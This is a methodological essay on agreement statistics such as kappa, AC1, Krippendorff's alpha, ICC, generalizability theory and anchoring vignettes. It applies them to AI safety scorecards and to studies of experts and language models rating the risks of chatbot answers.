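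Kappa and AC1 also differ in real data, though less sharply. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how people and language models grade AI answers, annotators answered yes to one question in only 11.8% of cases. For that question, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846.

A second drawback of AC1 is that there is no agreed standard for how high it should be. It is usually higher than kappa, so verbal labels designed for kappa overstate agreement when applied to AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls this use of the labels inappropriate, and *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth marks in shed milk teeth, reports both statistics for this reason.

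A simpler supplement is to calculate agreement on each answer separately. Agreement on yes is twice the number of joint yeses divided by the total number of yeses from both raters. In the example this is 2 / 12, or 17%, and the equivalent for no is 178 / 188, or 95%. Reporting both figures shows readers that the low agreement is on yes answers. *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines* sets out a plan to report agreement this way for scientific journals' written policies, which it rates with yes/no questions much as others rate AI companies' safety frameworks.

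### Ordered grades and missing raters

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which makes sense for yes/no questions but not for letter grades. Two reviewers who give a company a B and a C are closer than two who give it a B and an F. Weighted kappa takes this into account by charging each disagreement according to its distance on the scale:

weighted κ = 1 − (average charge observed) / (average charge expected by chance).

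Suppose two raters each sort 12 frameworks into four ordered levels, with three frameworks in each level. They agree on six frameworks and are one level apart on the other six. Unweighted kappa is (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.33. With linear weights, each disagreement is weighted by the number of levels between the two ratings. The average observed disagreement is 0.5 and the average expected by chance is 1.25, so kappa is 1 − 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.60. With quadratic weights, which square the distance, the averages are 0.5 and 2.5, so kappa is 0.80.

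A weighted kappa therefore means little unless the person reporting it also gives the weights. The numbers assigned to the levels matter too. SaferAI's scale, for instance, is unevenly spaced, so if the weights were based on its percentages, a one-level disagreement would count more in the middle of the scale than at the ends.

Cohen's kappa and its weighted version also assume that the same two people rate every item. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns that kappa is invalid for other designs, and that the mistake is easy to miss because the calculation still produces a number. Fleiss' kappa handles larger groups by averaging agreement over all pairs of raters for each item. The transparency index may not meet the two-rater assumption, since Bommasani and colleagues describe researchers as responsible for particular combinations of company and indicator, which suggests that the pairs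 changed. If all the researchers said yes at similar rates, though, the choice of coefficient would make little difference.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these statistics. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement one would expect by chance, from ratings paired without regard to which item they belong to. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement, so alpha works for yes/no answers, ordered levels and numbers. It also tolerates gaps like those in the AI Safety Index. If five of the seven reviewers grade a company on governance, alpha uses the ten pairs that those five grades form, and if only one does, that grade has no partner and drops out. The Future of Life Institute could publish an alpha for each domain without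 revealing anybody's grades.

Alpha shares kappa's weakness when scores bunch together. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), annotators rated the coherence of AI-written justifications on a scale from 0 to 10. Alpha was −0.043, slightly worse than chance, yet 92% of the pairs of ratings were within one point of each other. The items hardly differed in quality, so even small disagreements were as large as the differences between items. Something similar could happen in a domain of a safety scorecard where nearly every company deserves a D. A low alpha there would mean that the reviewers can't tell the companies apart, even though they may agree about how bad the companies are.

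### Agreement as a share of variance

When raters give numbers, analysts usually estimate reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC). A simple model treats each score as an overall average plus three other parts: how much better or worse the company is than average, how generous or severe the rater is, and whatever is left over. If V(c), V(r) and V(e) are the variances of those parts,

ICC for absolute agreement = V(c) / [V(c) + V(r) + V(e)],

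ICC for consistency = V(c) / [V(c) + V(e)].

The consistency version leaves out differences in reviewers' severity. Suppose one reviewer gives three companies 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 2, 3 and 4. Consistency is perfect because the second reviewer is always one point higher. V(c) is 1 and V(r) is 0.5, so absolute agreement is only 1 / 1.5 = 0.67.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistency may be enough for ranking, but that a fixed cut-off requires absolute agreement. If a regulator let companies release a model only if it scored at least 3, the two reviewers above would approve different companies.

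Consistency and absolute agreement can differ widely in practice. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), four language models judged AI responses that human experts had also rated. For empathy and helpfulness, consistency ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, but absolute agreement ranged from 0.29 to 0.74. For safety and relevance, absolute agreement was never above 0.28.

The ICC also helps show how the disagreements behind the transparency index's kappa of 0.67 affect company totals. There were 148 disagreements in 2023, or about 15 per company. If their directions were random, the two researchers' totals for a company would typically differ by about four points (the square root of 15), which implies an error variance of about 7.4 for one researcher's total. The variance between the companies' final totals was about 202, so the ICC is roughly 202 / (202 + 7.4), or 0.96.

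Totals are much more reliable than individual answers here, because errors partly cancel over 100 indicators and because the companies differed so much. Scoring errors could not have reversed Meta's lead over Amazon, 54 to 12. But OpenAI finished only one point ahead of Stability AI, and another pair of researchers could easily have reversed their order. The 0.96 is also too high if the errors were not random. For example, a researcher who overlooked one important document might have missed several points for the same company.

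### From one rater to a panel

Scorecards often publish a panel's average, which should be steadier than one member's score. Averaging over k raters keeps the real differences between companies but divides the variance of independent errors by k. If ρ is the reliability of one rater, then ρ is the real share of the variance and 1 − ρ is the error share, so the reliability of the average is

ρₖ = ρ / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

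This is the Spearman–Brown formula. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), for which three psychiatrists rated chatbot answers, the ICC for a single rater was 0.269. For the average of three, the formula gives

(3 × 0.269) / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.807 / 1.538 = 0.525,

which is the value that the study reports. Eight such raters would reach 0.746 and nine would reach 0.768, so a panel would need nine members to get to 0.75. Getting to 0.90 would take 25. If the AI Safety Index's reviewers were individually no more reliable than these psychiatrists, an average over all seven would have a reliability of 0.72, but nobody outside the institute can check.

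Papers usually show in the notation whether an ICC is for a single rater or a panel's average. ICC(2,1) measures the absolute agreement of single raters drawn from a larger pool, and ICC(2,3) measures the same for the average of three raters. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten forms of the ICC, so an "ICC of 0.5" is hard to interpret unless the form is given. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, scores for patient safety had an ICC of 0.246 for one rater and 0.494 for three, so quoting only the second number would make individual raters seem about twice as reliable as they were.

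The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters are interchangeable, meaning that they are in effect drawn at random from one pool and their errors are independent and similar in size. If all the reviewers rely on the same mistaken news article, their errors will be correlated, and averaging their scores will not remove them.

A panel may also contain two camps, one worried mainly about fraud and the other about losing control of AI. Adding reviewers in the same proportions makes the average more stable but hides the camps' disagreement, and a panel with a different mix would give a different grade. The psychiatrists differed from one another in consistent ways, so nine of them might produce a steady average without agreeing on what a good answer is.

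### Separating companies, raters, criteria and occasions

Raters are only one source of error. A company's grade might also change with different criteria, or if the same raters scored the same evidence a month later. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others developed for educational and psychological tests, extends the ICC to all these sources at once. An analyst estimates how much variance each source contributes, then uses the estimates to work out how many raters and criteria a scorecard needs.

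The sources can also combine. A reviewer may be unusually harsh on one company in particular, and a company may be strong on some criteria and weak on others. In the version that Stanford AIMS Lab presents, adapted here to companies (c), raters (r) and criteria or items (i), the reliability of a ranking is

G = V(c) / [V(c) + V(cr)/nᵣ + V(ci)/nᵢ + V(cri)/(nᵣnᵢ)],

where nᵣ and nᵢ are the numbers of raters and criteria. V(cr) is the variance from raters' particular views of particular companies, V(ci) is the variance from companies' uneven performance across criteria, and V(cri) is everything left over.

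Suppose a trial of a new rubric gives 0.40 for V(c), 0.20 for V(cr), 0.60 for V(ci) and 0.80 for V(cri). With seven raters and four criteria, G is 0.40 / 0.607 = 0.66. Doubling the raters to 14 raises G only to 0.69, while doubling the criteria to eight raises it to 0.77. Even with unlimited raters, G could not exceed 0.73, because four criteria are too few to sample everything the rubric is supposed to cover. An organisation that looked only at agreement between raters would spend money on more raters when adding criteria would improve G more.

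To include occasions in the analysis, the analyst would need the same raters to score the same evidence again after enough time to forget their first answers. If scores are compared with a fixed pass mark rather than ranked, the analyst also has to count raters' overall severity and criteria's overall difficulty as error.

Ideally, every rater scores every company on every criterion more than once, because one score isn't enough to distinguish a rater's settled view of a company from a momentary slip. Even then, the estimate of V(c) will be imprecise with only 9 or 13 companies.

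The theory also treats the criteria as a sample from a larger set of equally suitable ones. The 2025 transparency index comes close to being a new sample, since Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and introduced 55 completely new ones. But some criteria are not replaceable. For example, a question on board structure can't substitute for a safety rubric's only question on whether thieves could steal a model's weights.

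### Cut-offs and the choice of statistic

Bommasani and colleagues call their kappa of 0.67 "substantial". The word comes from a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

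Conventions differ by field, so a coefficient of 0.67 can count as substantial, good or barely usable. Domenic Cicchetti's guidelines for psychological tests call an ICC below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good and 0.75 or more excellent. Krippendorff, who developed his alpha for analyzing texts and other media, wanted at least 0.80 but accepted values down to about 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

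The choice of statistic can also change how agreement is labelled. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, which is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be substantial. The same happens when researchers switch from single raters to averages. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for one annotator was 0.571, below the minimum Krippendorff recommends, while the ICC for the panel averages was 0.802, which is good on another common scale.

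*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement statistics, argues that scores depend so heavily on the task that relative comparisons are more informative than absolute ones. By that standard, the improvement in the transparency index's agreement score since 2023 is more informative than the label "substantial", although the indicators changed over that period, which makes the comparison less clean.

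Reliability can also be converted into an error bar on each score, which allows a direct comparison with the gaps that matter. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the formula:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability).

Suppose companies' overall grades in a safety index had a standard deviation of 0.7 grade points and a reliability of 0.75, which Cicchetti would call excellent. The standard error of measurement would be 0.7 × √0.25 = 0.35, or about one step on a scale of letter grades. A C+ and a B- would be practically indistinguishable. The same reliability might be enough for deciding only whether to avoid companies with an F.

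Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, writes that many studies use the wrong statistic or leave out details that readers need to interpret it. The right statistic depends mostly on the rating scale, the number of raters, whether the same people rate everything, and what users will do with the result.

| Rubric and raters | Statistic | What to check |
|---|---|---|
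| Yes/no criteria, the same two raters throughout | Cohen's kappa | How common each answer is |
| Yes/no criteria, larger or changing groups of raters | Fleiss' kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha if ratings are missing | How common each answer is |
| Yes/no criteria, nearly all answers the same | Separate agreement on yes and on no, with kappa and AC1 side by side | Whether the rare answer is the important one |
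| Ordered levels or letter grades, the same two raters | Weighted kappa | Which weights the analyst used |
| Ordered levels or letter grades, several raters, some grades missing | Krippendorff's alpha for ordered data | Whether the scores bunch together |
| Numerical scores that users will rank | ICC for consistency | Whether gaps between companies exceed the error |
| Numerical scores that users will compare with a pass mark | ICC for absolute agreement | Differences in severity between raters |
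| Average score of a panel | ICC for the average of k raters | Whether the raters are interchangeable |
| Many criteria, several raters, repeated scoring | Generalizability study | Whether there are enough companies to estimate each source of variance |

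## How far experts agree when they rate AI risk

Studies of how far experts agree on AI risk have mostly found low agreement. The most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where experts grade chatbots' answers, so it applies only by analogy to scorecards that grade companies, such as the AI Safety Index. But the raters in these studies had advantages that a scorecard's reviewers often lack, including similar professional training, short texts to judge and a description of each level of the rating scale.

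### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, three certified psychiatrists graded four language models' responses to invented users with mental health problems. The 360 responses covered ten ways of doing harm, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions or encouraging someone to keep drinking. In a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists went through the scales and discussed practice cases they disagreed on. Each then independently scored every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

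The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, which is poor by Cicchetti's guidelines. The table lists these values next to each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | ICC, single rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
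| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous situations. The research team measured disagreement by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the three scores from their mean (two 4s and a 5 give 0.44). The deviation was 0.602 for responses to users with hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. The lowest figure was 0.461, for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

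The gap between suicide and ADHD is modest but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022). It doesn't show that ratings were less reliable for suicide, because the suicide responses may have differed more in quality and the study doesn't report an ICC for each type of risk.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three different approaches. Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold response as a failure. Rater C stressed cultural context and how little information a chatbot has about the user. The team concludes that these are three defensible philosophies of care, and that neither more training nor more raters would reconcile them.

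On this view, averaging hides a disagreement that users should know about. For boundaries, Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), including 163 of the 170 that Rater A scored 4. Averaging the two scores for those 163 responses gives a 3, which in the rubric means a response with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive, although neither rater judged them that way.

### Differences in values or faults in measurement

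The team attributes the disagreement to real differences of opinion, in which case a panel's average grade for AI risk may be a compromise that no panelist believes in. If the disagreement instead comes from faults in measurement, a better rubric could remove much of it. The study's data fit the measurement explanation better than the team acknowledges, though probably not completely.

The rubric's wording probably contributed a lot to the raters' disagreement over boundaries, which the team presents as its main example of a clash of values. Level 2 is for a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. Level 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and, when warranted, a recommendation to see a professional. A response that recommends a professional, diagnoses nothing and never mentions that it comes from an AI fits neither level. Rater C gave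 high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI, which is close to the level 4 requirement. Rater A accepted any response that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

One could split this factor into two yes/no questions: does the response say it comes from an AI, and does it recommend professional help? The psychiatrists would probably agree on most of the answers. They might still disagree about how much it matters to remind users that they are talking to an AI, but readers could then see that this was the point in dispute and that it reflected a real difference in values.

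Krippendorff's alpha can be negative simply because some raters are consistently harsher than others. The alpha of −0.203 for boundaries therefore doesn't necessarily mean, as the team concludes, that when one rater scored high, others scored low. Suppose three raters score every response 4, 4 and 2 respectively. Two scores for the same response would differ two-thirds of the time. Two scores drawn at random from all the scores would differ only four-ninths of the time, because some pairs would come from the same rater. The observed disagreement is 1.5 times the expected disagreement, so alpha is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, even though no rater's score falls when another's rises.

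The team treats Rater C's high scores for severity and likelihood of harm as a sign that Rater C saw the most danger, and presents this as part of a coherent outlook. But in the published rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, so Rater C saw the least danger. If high scores had meant danger, all three psychiatrists would have considered the typical response very harmful. Someone can reasonably think that chatbots are both harmless and inadequate, but the team describes a different outlook.

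The factors also overlap. Scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, and the team infers that the psychiatrists relied on an overall sense of risk. That may be so, but they had little choice when a response was harmless, because the rubric places such a response on the top level of both scales. Overlap can't explain why raters disagree with one another, but it does mean that the eight low coefficients amount to fewer than eight separate findings.

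A narrow range of scores could also lower the ICC, especially for harm, where most scores were near the top of the scale. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a language model rated the risk level of 57 treatment plans twice. It gave the same answer 88% of the time, but kappa was only 0.16 because the model put 52 of the 57 plans in the highest category.

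A study of diabetes care gives a better idea of how much the range matters. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, asked six senior clinicians to rate 288 answers to patients' questions. A chatbot had written half of them and the clinicians themselves the other half, though nobody rated their own. The ICC for overall quality was 0.272, almost the same as the psychiatrists' 0.269 for all factors together. Agreement tended to be higher on qualities where the chatbot's lead over the clinicians was larger:

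| Quality | Chatbot's lead, in points out of 5 | ICC, single rater |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 1.06 | 0.324 |
| Actionability | 0.99 | 0.324 |
| Personalisation | 0.87 | 0.219 |
| Clarity | 0.71 | 0.214 |
| Clinical accuracy | 0.56 | 0.087 |
| Guideline adherence | 0.50 | 0.102 |

The clinicians rating the answers agreed more about empathy than about accuracy, probably because the chatbot was so much warmer that every rater noticed. One would expect the reverse if values were the main source of disagreement. When Guo and colleagues analysed the two kinds of answer separately, the ICC for overall quality fell to 0.154 for the chatbot's answers and 0.045 for the clinicians'. The narrower range of scores within each group doesn't fully explain the drop, because the clinicians' answers received more varied scores than the chatbot's, yet agreement on them was no higher.

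The small number of psychiatrists limits either interpretation. The team calculated the narrow 95% confidence interval for their pooled ICC (0.245 to 0.293) by resampling, but 360 responses from three people can't show how much another three would agree. Each philosophy also had only one rater, so differences between philosophies can't be separated from differences between individuals. A proper test would recruit several raters for each philosophy and check whether they agree more within groups than between them. It would also have them score some responses twice, because the psychiatrists scored each response only once and may have been inconsistent.

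The team doubts that more training would have helped, because prolonged discussion might make experts conform, and their ratings would then reflect the group's opinion. That is a good reason not to discuss the cases experts are about to rate, but a weaker reason not to clarify what the levels mean. A second session after the first 30 responses would probably have exposed the confusion over the boundaries between levels, since Rater C would already have given a long run of 2s.

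Values probably explain some of the disagreement, because the interviews show that the psychiatrists wanted different things from a chatbot. The team's advice to ask experts about their approach before they start rating would also help with AI scorecards. Reviewers could say in advance whether they worry more about fraud or about losing control of AI, and the publisher could report each group's grades separately.

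### Different professions and undefined scales

*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) compared ratings from 11 technical experts with those from 20 experts in law, ethics, human resources and management. Both groups rated 100 work activities by how bad it would be if an AI got them wrong, from 1 (a minor inefficiency) to 5 (injury or death).

On average, the managers and lawyers gave scores close to those of the technical experts. Gao and Huang divided the activities into three sets by how much four language models had disagreed about them, and the managers and lawyers scored higher by 0.03, 0.15 and 0.17 points in the three sets.

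Gao and Huang put more emphasis on a gap of 0.35 points, which they attribute to experts' sense of legal and professional accountability. But this gap separates the managers and lawyers from the language models, and only on the activities where the models disagreed most. Where the models agreed, both groups of experts saw slightly less risk than the models did. The managers and lawyers were also briefed on current AI before they began, which may have brought their ratings closer to the technical group's. Two groups can have the same average while their members disagree widely, so the result doesn't show that the experts agreed. It does suggest that a panel's mix of professions may matter less than feared.

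An older study shows how low agreement can fall when a scale has no real descriptions of its levels. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that helps people foresee harms from AI applications they are building. Its 42 participants listed 989 possible harms from applications such as an email summariser or a maths tutor. Three raters, drawn from seven people with experience in responsible AI, scored each harm. They used a four-point scale to rate how far they agreed that the harm was likely to occur and that it would severely affect the people concerned.

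The average weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Agreement may have been low partly because "likely" had no specified time frame or number of users. One rater could have imagined a single student using the maths tutor, and another a million students over several years. The raters were also not specialists in areas such as education, and four of the seven belonged to the research team.

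If kappa is roughly the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three raters a reliability of only 0.33 on likelihood and 0.23 on severity. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in likelihood or severity between harms that people identified with the researchers' tool and harms identified with an existing guide, and concluded that the quality of the harms was consistent. With ratings this noisy, they could easily have missed a real difference.

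### Specific and global items

Raters seem to agree more when they score a particular action than when they give an overall impression. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, compared two AI systems with family doctors in simulated video consultations. Junior doctors played the patients and scored each consultation as soon as it ended. They used a case-specific rubric, with items such as whether the doctor had checked for warning signs that matter in back pain, and a rubric that was the same for every case, with general ratings such as how clearly the doctor explained things.

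In ten scenarios, two junior doctors each played the patient, so Shah and colleagues could check whether the two ranked the systems and the doctors in the same order. The researchers used Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It ranged from 0.55 to 0.92 for the case-specific scores and from −0.06 to 0.86 for the general ratings.

These ranges exaggerate the difference between the rubrics. The median is 0.61 for the seven case-specific domains and 0.49 for the 14 general ratings. Each case-specific score also adds up several questions, which makes it more stable than a single rating. The two junior doctors took part in separate consultations, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between those consultations.

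Within the general rubric, raters agreed closely on whether the doctor had asked about family history (0.86) and past illnesses (0.73), but agreement was low on clear explanation (0.14) and absent on dealing with the patient's concerns (−0.06). Agreement apparently depends on whether an item names something a rater can see happen or fail to happen, rather than on whether it belongs to a general rubric.

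The case-specific items also exposed faults that the general ones did not. The better AI system scored fairly close to the doctors on diagnosis and management plans under the general rubric, but under the case-specific rubric it earned 67% of the available points for detecting warning signs, against 87% for the doctors. In the depression case, it failed to screen properly for self-harm. This would be easy to miss in a general rating of the conversation, because the system was fluent even when it left out important questions.

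For rating AI companies, this favours detailed questions like SaferAI's over a single grade for a broad area such as governance. But the gain in agreement is less useful if the questions raters answer most consistently are also the least important. For example, raters can agree on whether a company has promised an outside audit much more easily than on whether the audit will be any good.

### Language models as raters

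Language models can apply a rubric thousands of times at little cost, and their agreement follows a somewhat similar pattern. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) had three models from different companies grade 1,200 answers to patients' questions. The models scored the severity of six kinds of risky language, each from 0 to 5.

| Kind of language | Krippendorff's alpha for severity |
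|---|---|
| Doses | 0.71 |
| How urgently to seek care | 0.66 |
| Drugs that should not be combined | 0.62 |
| Instructions to start, stop or change a treatment | 0.53 |
| Overconfident claims | 0.31 |
| Advice involving high-risk drugs | 0.19 |

Only the first is above 0.67, the minimum Krippendorff accepts for tentative conclusions. Doshi says the pattern arises because the first four kinds have clear verbal cues, while the last two require clinical judgment. That is plausible, but the last two also have verbal cues. The rubric takes its high-risk drugs from a published list, and it counts a claim as overconfident only if no hedge such as "might" or "possibly" appears nearby. Raters may disagree about what these rules leave open, such as whether an answer mentions a drug as advice or as background.

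One of Doshi's main findings is that some medically trained models make more overconfident claims than general ones. The category used to measure this had an alpha of only 0.31, so the individual scores are doubtful. However, the direction was the same in both pairs of models, and for at least two of the three judges in each pair. Doshi has not yet compared the judges' scores with clinicians' scores.

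A single language model can repeat its own scores much more closely. In the study by Tempest-Walters, the 57 treatment plans were for 19 fictional rheumatology patients, with one plan per patient from a specialist board and one from each of two older GPT models. Besides risk level, the judging model scored how well each plan followed official guidelines and how well evidence supported the plan's reasoning. Across two rounds of scoring, the ICC was 0.83 for guidelines and 0.77 for evidence.

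This result is less impressive than it sounds. The model ran at a setting that minimises random variation, so it should mostly have repeated its judgements, and consistent judgements can still be wrong.

GPT-4 averaged 2.11 out of 3 for evidence, and the specialists averaged 1.95. Tempest-Walters attributes this to the specialists' brief explanations and their use of evidence from outside the guideline the model was given. If so, the score measured how closely an explanation matched one document rather than its medical quality.

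Language models may be most useful for testing a rubric before experts use it. If several models assign different levels to the same risk, the wording probably needs revising. High agreement is weaker evidence that the wording is clear, because models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

### What the scorecards disclose

Of the major scorecards, only the Foundation Model Transparency Index publishes how often its scorers agreed before they discussed their answers, but it measures disclosure rather than risk. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, which may help them be frank about powerful companies. AI Lab Watch, which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched in 2024, is largely one person's work, so there is little agreement between raters to report.

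SaferAI explains its process in more detail. One person scored each criterion first, then reviewers examined the scores and the group discussed them until little disagreement remained. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, because a reviewer might remember a paragraph in a company's framework that the first scorer missed.

When a group discusses its scores until disagreement is minimal, the final agreement can't show whether another group would have reached the same scores. Suppose the first scorer gives a company 50% for risk tolerance and writes down a plausible reason. A reviewer who would have given 10% after reading the framework alone now starts from 50%, and may settle for 25% or decide that the point isn't worth an argument. The final record shows agreement in either case, just as it would if both had chosen the same score independently. Low disagreement at the end is therefore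 better evidence that the group followed the procedure than that the rubric is reliable.

The calibration session in the psychiatrist study also involved discussion, but it came before the ratings and used different cases, so the study could still find so much disagreement. If the psychiatrists had discussed each of the 360 responses until they agreed, their final scores might have looked perfectly reliable, and the study would not have revealed that one of them was giving nearly every response a 2 for boundaries.

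Two people could score each criterion separately and save their scores before comparing notes, which would keep the original scores independent while still giving the scorers the benefits of discussion. If scoring everything twice would cost too much, they could do this for a sample. SaferAI, for example, could ask outsiders to score 78 of its 780 combinations of company and criterion, giving them the relevant frameworks but not the published scores or reasoning. The results would show which criteria other people can apply consistently, and whether the small differences in score between the leading companies are larger than the differences between scorers.

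## Anchoring vignettes: correcting for how raters use the scale

Two reviewers can draw the same conclusions from the same evidence about a company and still give it different grades, because one of them expects more for a B. Agreement statistics measure the overall effect of such differences, but not what each reviewer means by a B. Anchoring vignettes, short fictional cases that every reviewer scores on the same scale as the real ones, can reveal this. A reviewer who gives the fictional cases lower scores than another does is probably stricter, and an analyst can adjust that reviewer's scores on the real cases accordingly.

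### The survey problem behind the method

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced the method for surveys that compare countries. It quotes the economist Amartya Sen on illness in India. People in Kerala live longer than people in other Indian states but report by far the most illness, while people in Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, report very little. Americans report even more illness than Keralans. Taken at face value, these answers would suggest that Bihar is healthier than the United States.

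King and colleagues found a similar reversal when they asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election and nothing comparable had happened in China, yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say. The respondents also rated how much say five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water had. One of the five supported an opposition candidate who was about to win on the issue, while another could not vote, thought nobody in government cared and suffered in silence.

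Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of the man who suffered in silence. Adjusting for how each country used the scale turned China's lead of 0.67 standard deviations into a deficit of 0.36.

Nobody has an independent measure of how much say people have in politics, but King and colleagues could check the method on eyesight. Chinese and Slovak respondents reported about the same difficulty recognising someone across a road. After correction with the vignettes, the Chinese respondents appeared to see considerably worse, and an eye chart test showed the same.

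### The correction by hand

Suppose a rubric scores outside testing of new models from 1 to 5, and reviewers first score three fictional AI developers:

- Alder tests its own models and publishes nothing about the results.
- Birch gives an outside laboratory one week with each new model and keeps the findings private.
- Cedar gives outside laboratories two months, lets them publish, and delays release until it has fixed any serious problems.

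Two reviewers then score the same real company.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Real company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Reviewer 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Both reviewers give the company a 3, so an agreement statistic would show perfect agreement. But Reviewer 1 thinks the company is better than Birch and worse than Cedar, while Reviewer 2 thinks it is no better than Birch.

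King and colleagues replace each score with a position relative to the vignettes. With three vignettes there are seven positions: 1 is below Alder, 2 level with Alder, 3 between Alder and Birch, 4 level with Birch, 5 between Birch and Cedar, 6 level with Cedar, and 7 above Cedar. Reviewer 1's score becomes a 5 and Reviewer 2's becomes a 4.

Reviewer 2 is one point more generous throughout, so subtracting a point from all of Reviewer 2's scores would have worked too. The vignettes can also correct for differences that aren't constant, such as a reviewer who never gives a 1 or a 5.

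The seven positions give only an order. An analyst who is willing to treat scores as distances can use a formula that King and colleagues give for two vignettes:

position = (company's score − weak vignette's score) / (strong vignette's score − weak vignette's score).

With Alder set at 0 and Cedar at 1, Reviewer 1 puts the company at (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.67 and Reviewer 2 puts it at (3 − 2) / (5 − 2) = 0.33. Both put Birch at 0.33. This calculation treats the steps between scores as equal. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) offers some support for that, since it found that most survey respondents treat the steps of a scale as equal or nearly equal. Reviewers may not do so with a rubric such as SaferAI's, whose levels are deliberately uneven.

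*Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality*, which applies the seven-step version to personality questionnaires, describes two complications. Raters may give two vignettes the same score, or put them in an unexpected order. Suppose a third reviewer gives Alder, Birch and Cedar 2, 3 and 3, and the company a 3. The company is then level with both Birch and Cedar, so its position could be 4, 5 or 6. A tie matters only if the company gets the same score as the tied vignettes. If the reviewer had given the company a 4, its position would be 7.

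When a rater scores vignettes in an unexpected order, King and colleagues treat them as tied. This is reasonable if the rater made a slip, but the rater may have intended that order. For example, a reviewer might score Birch below Alder because a week of private testing gives false reassurance, which could be worse than no outside testing.

### Models with a threshold for each rater

The recoding throws away information when there are ties, and every rater has to score every vignette. A statistical model can allow for random slips and combine all the scores at once. It assumes that each company has a true position z on a continuous scale, which each reviewer perceives with some error. The reviewer then chooses the level whose range contains the perceived position. If a level runs from B to T for a particular reviewer, and σ is the typical size of that reviewer's errors,

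probability of choosing that level = F[(T − z) / σ] − F[(B − z) / σ],

where F gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value.

Suppose a company's true position is 0.4 and both reviewers perceive it with errors of about 0.5. The stricter reviewer gives a 3 when the perceived position is between 0 and 1, so the chance of a 3 is 67%. The more generous reviewer gives a 3 when it is between −1 and 0, so the chance of a 3 is only 21%, and the chance of a 4 or 5 is 79%. In practice the analyst knows only the scores and has to infer the thresholds from them. Vignettes make this easier because each has the same true position for every reviewer.

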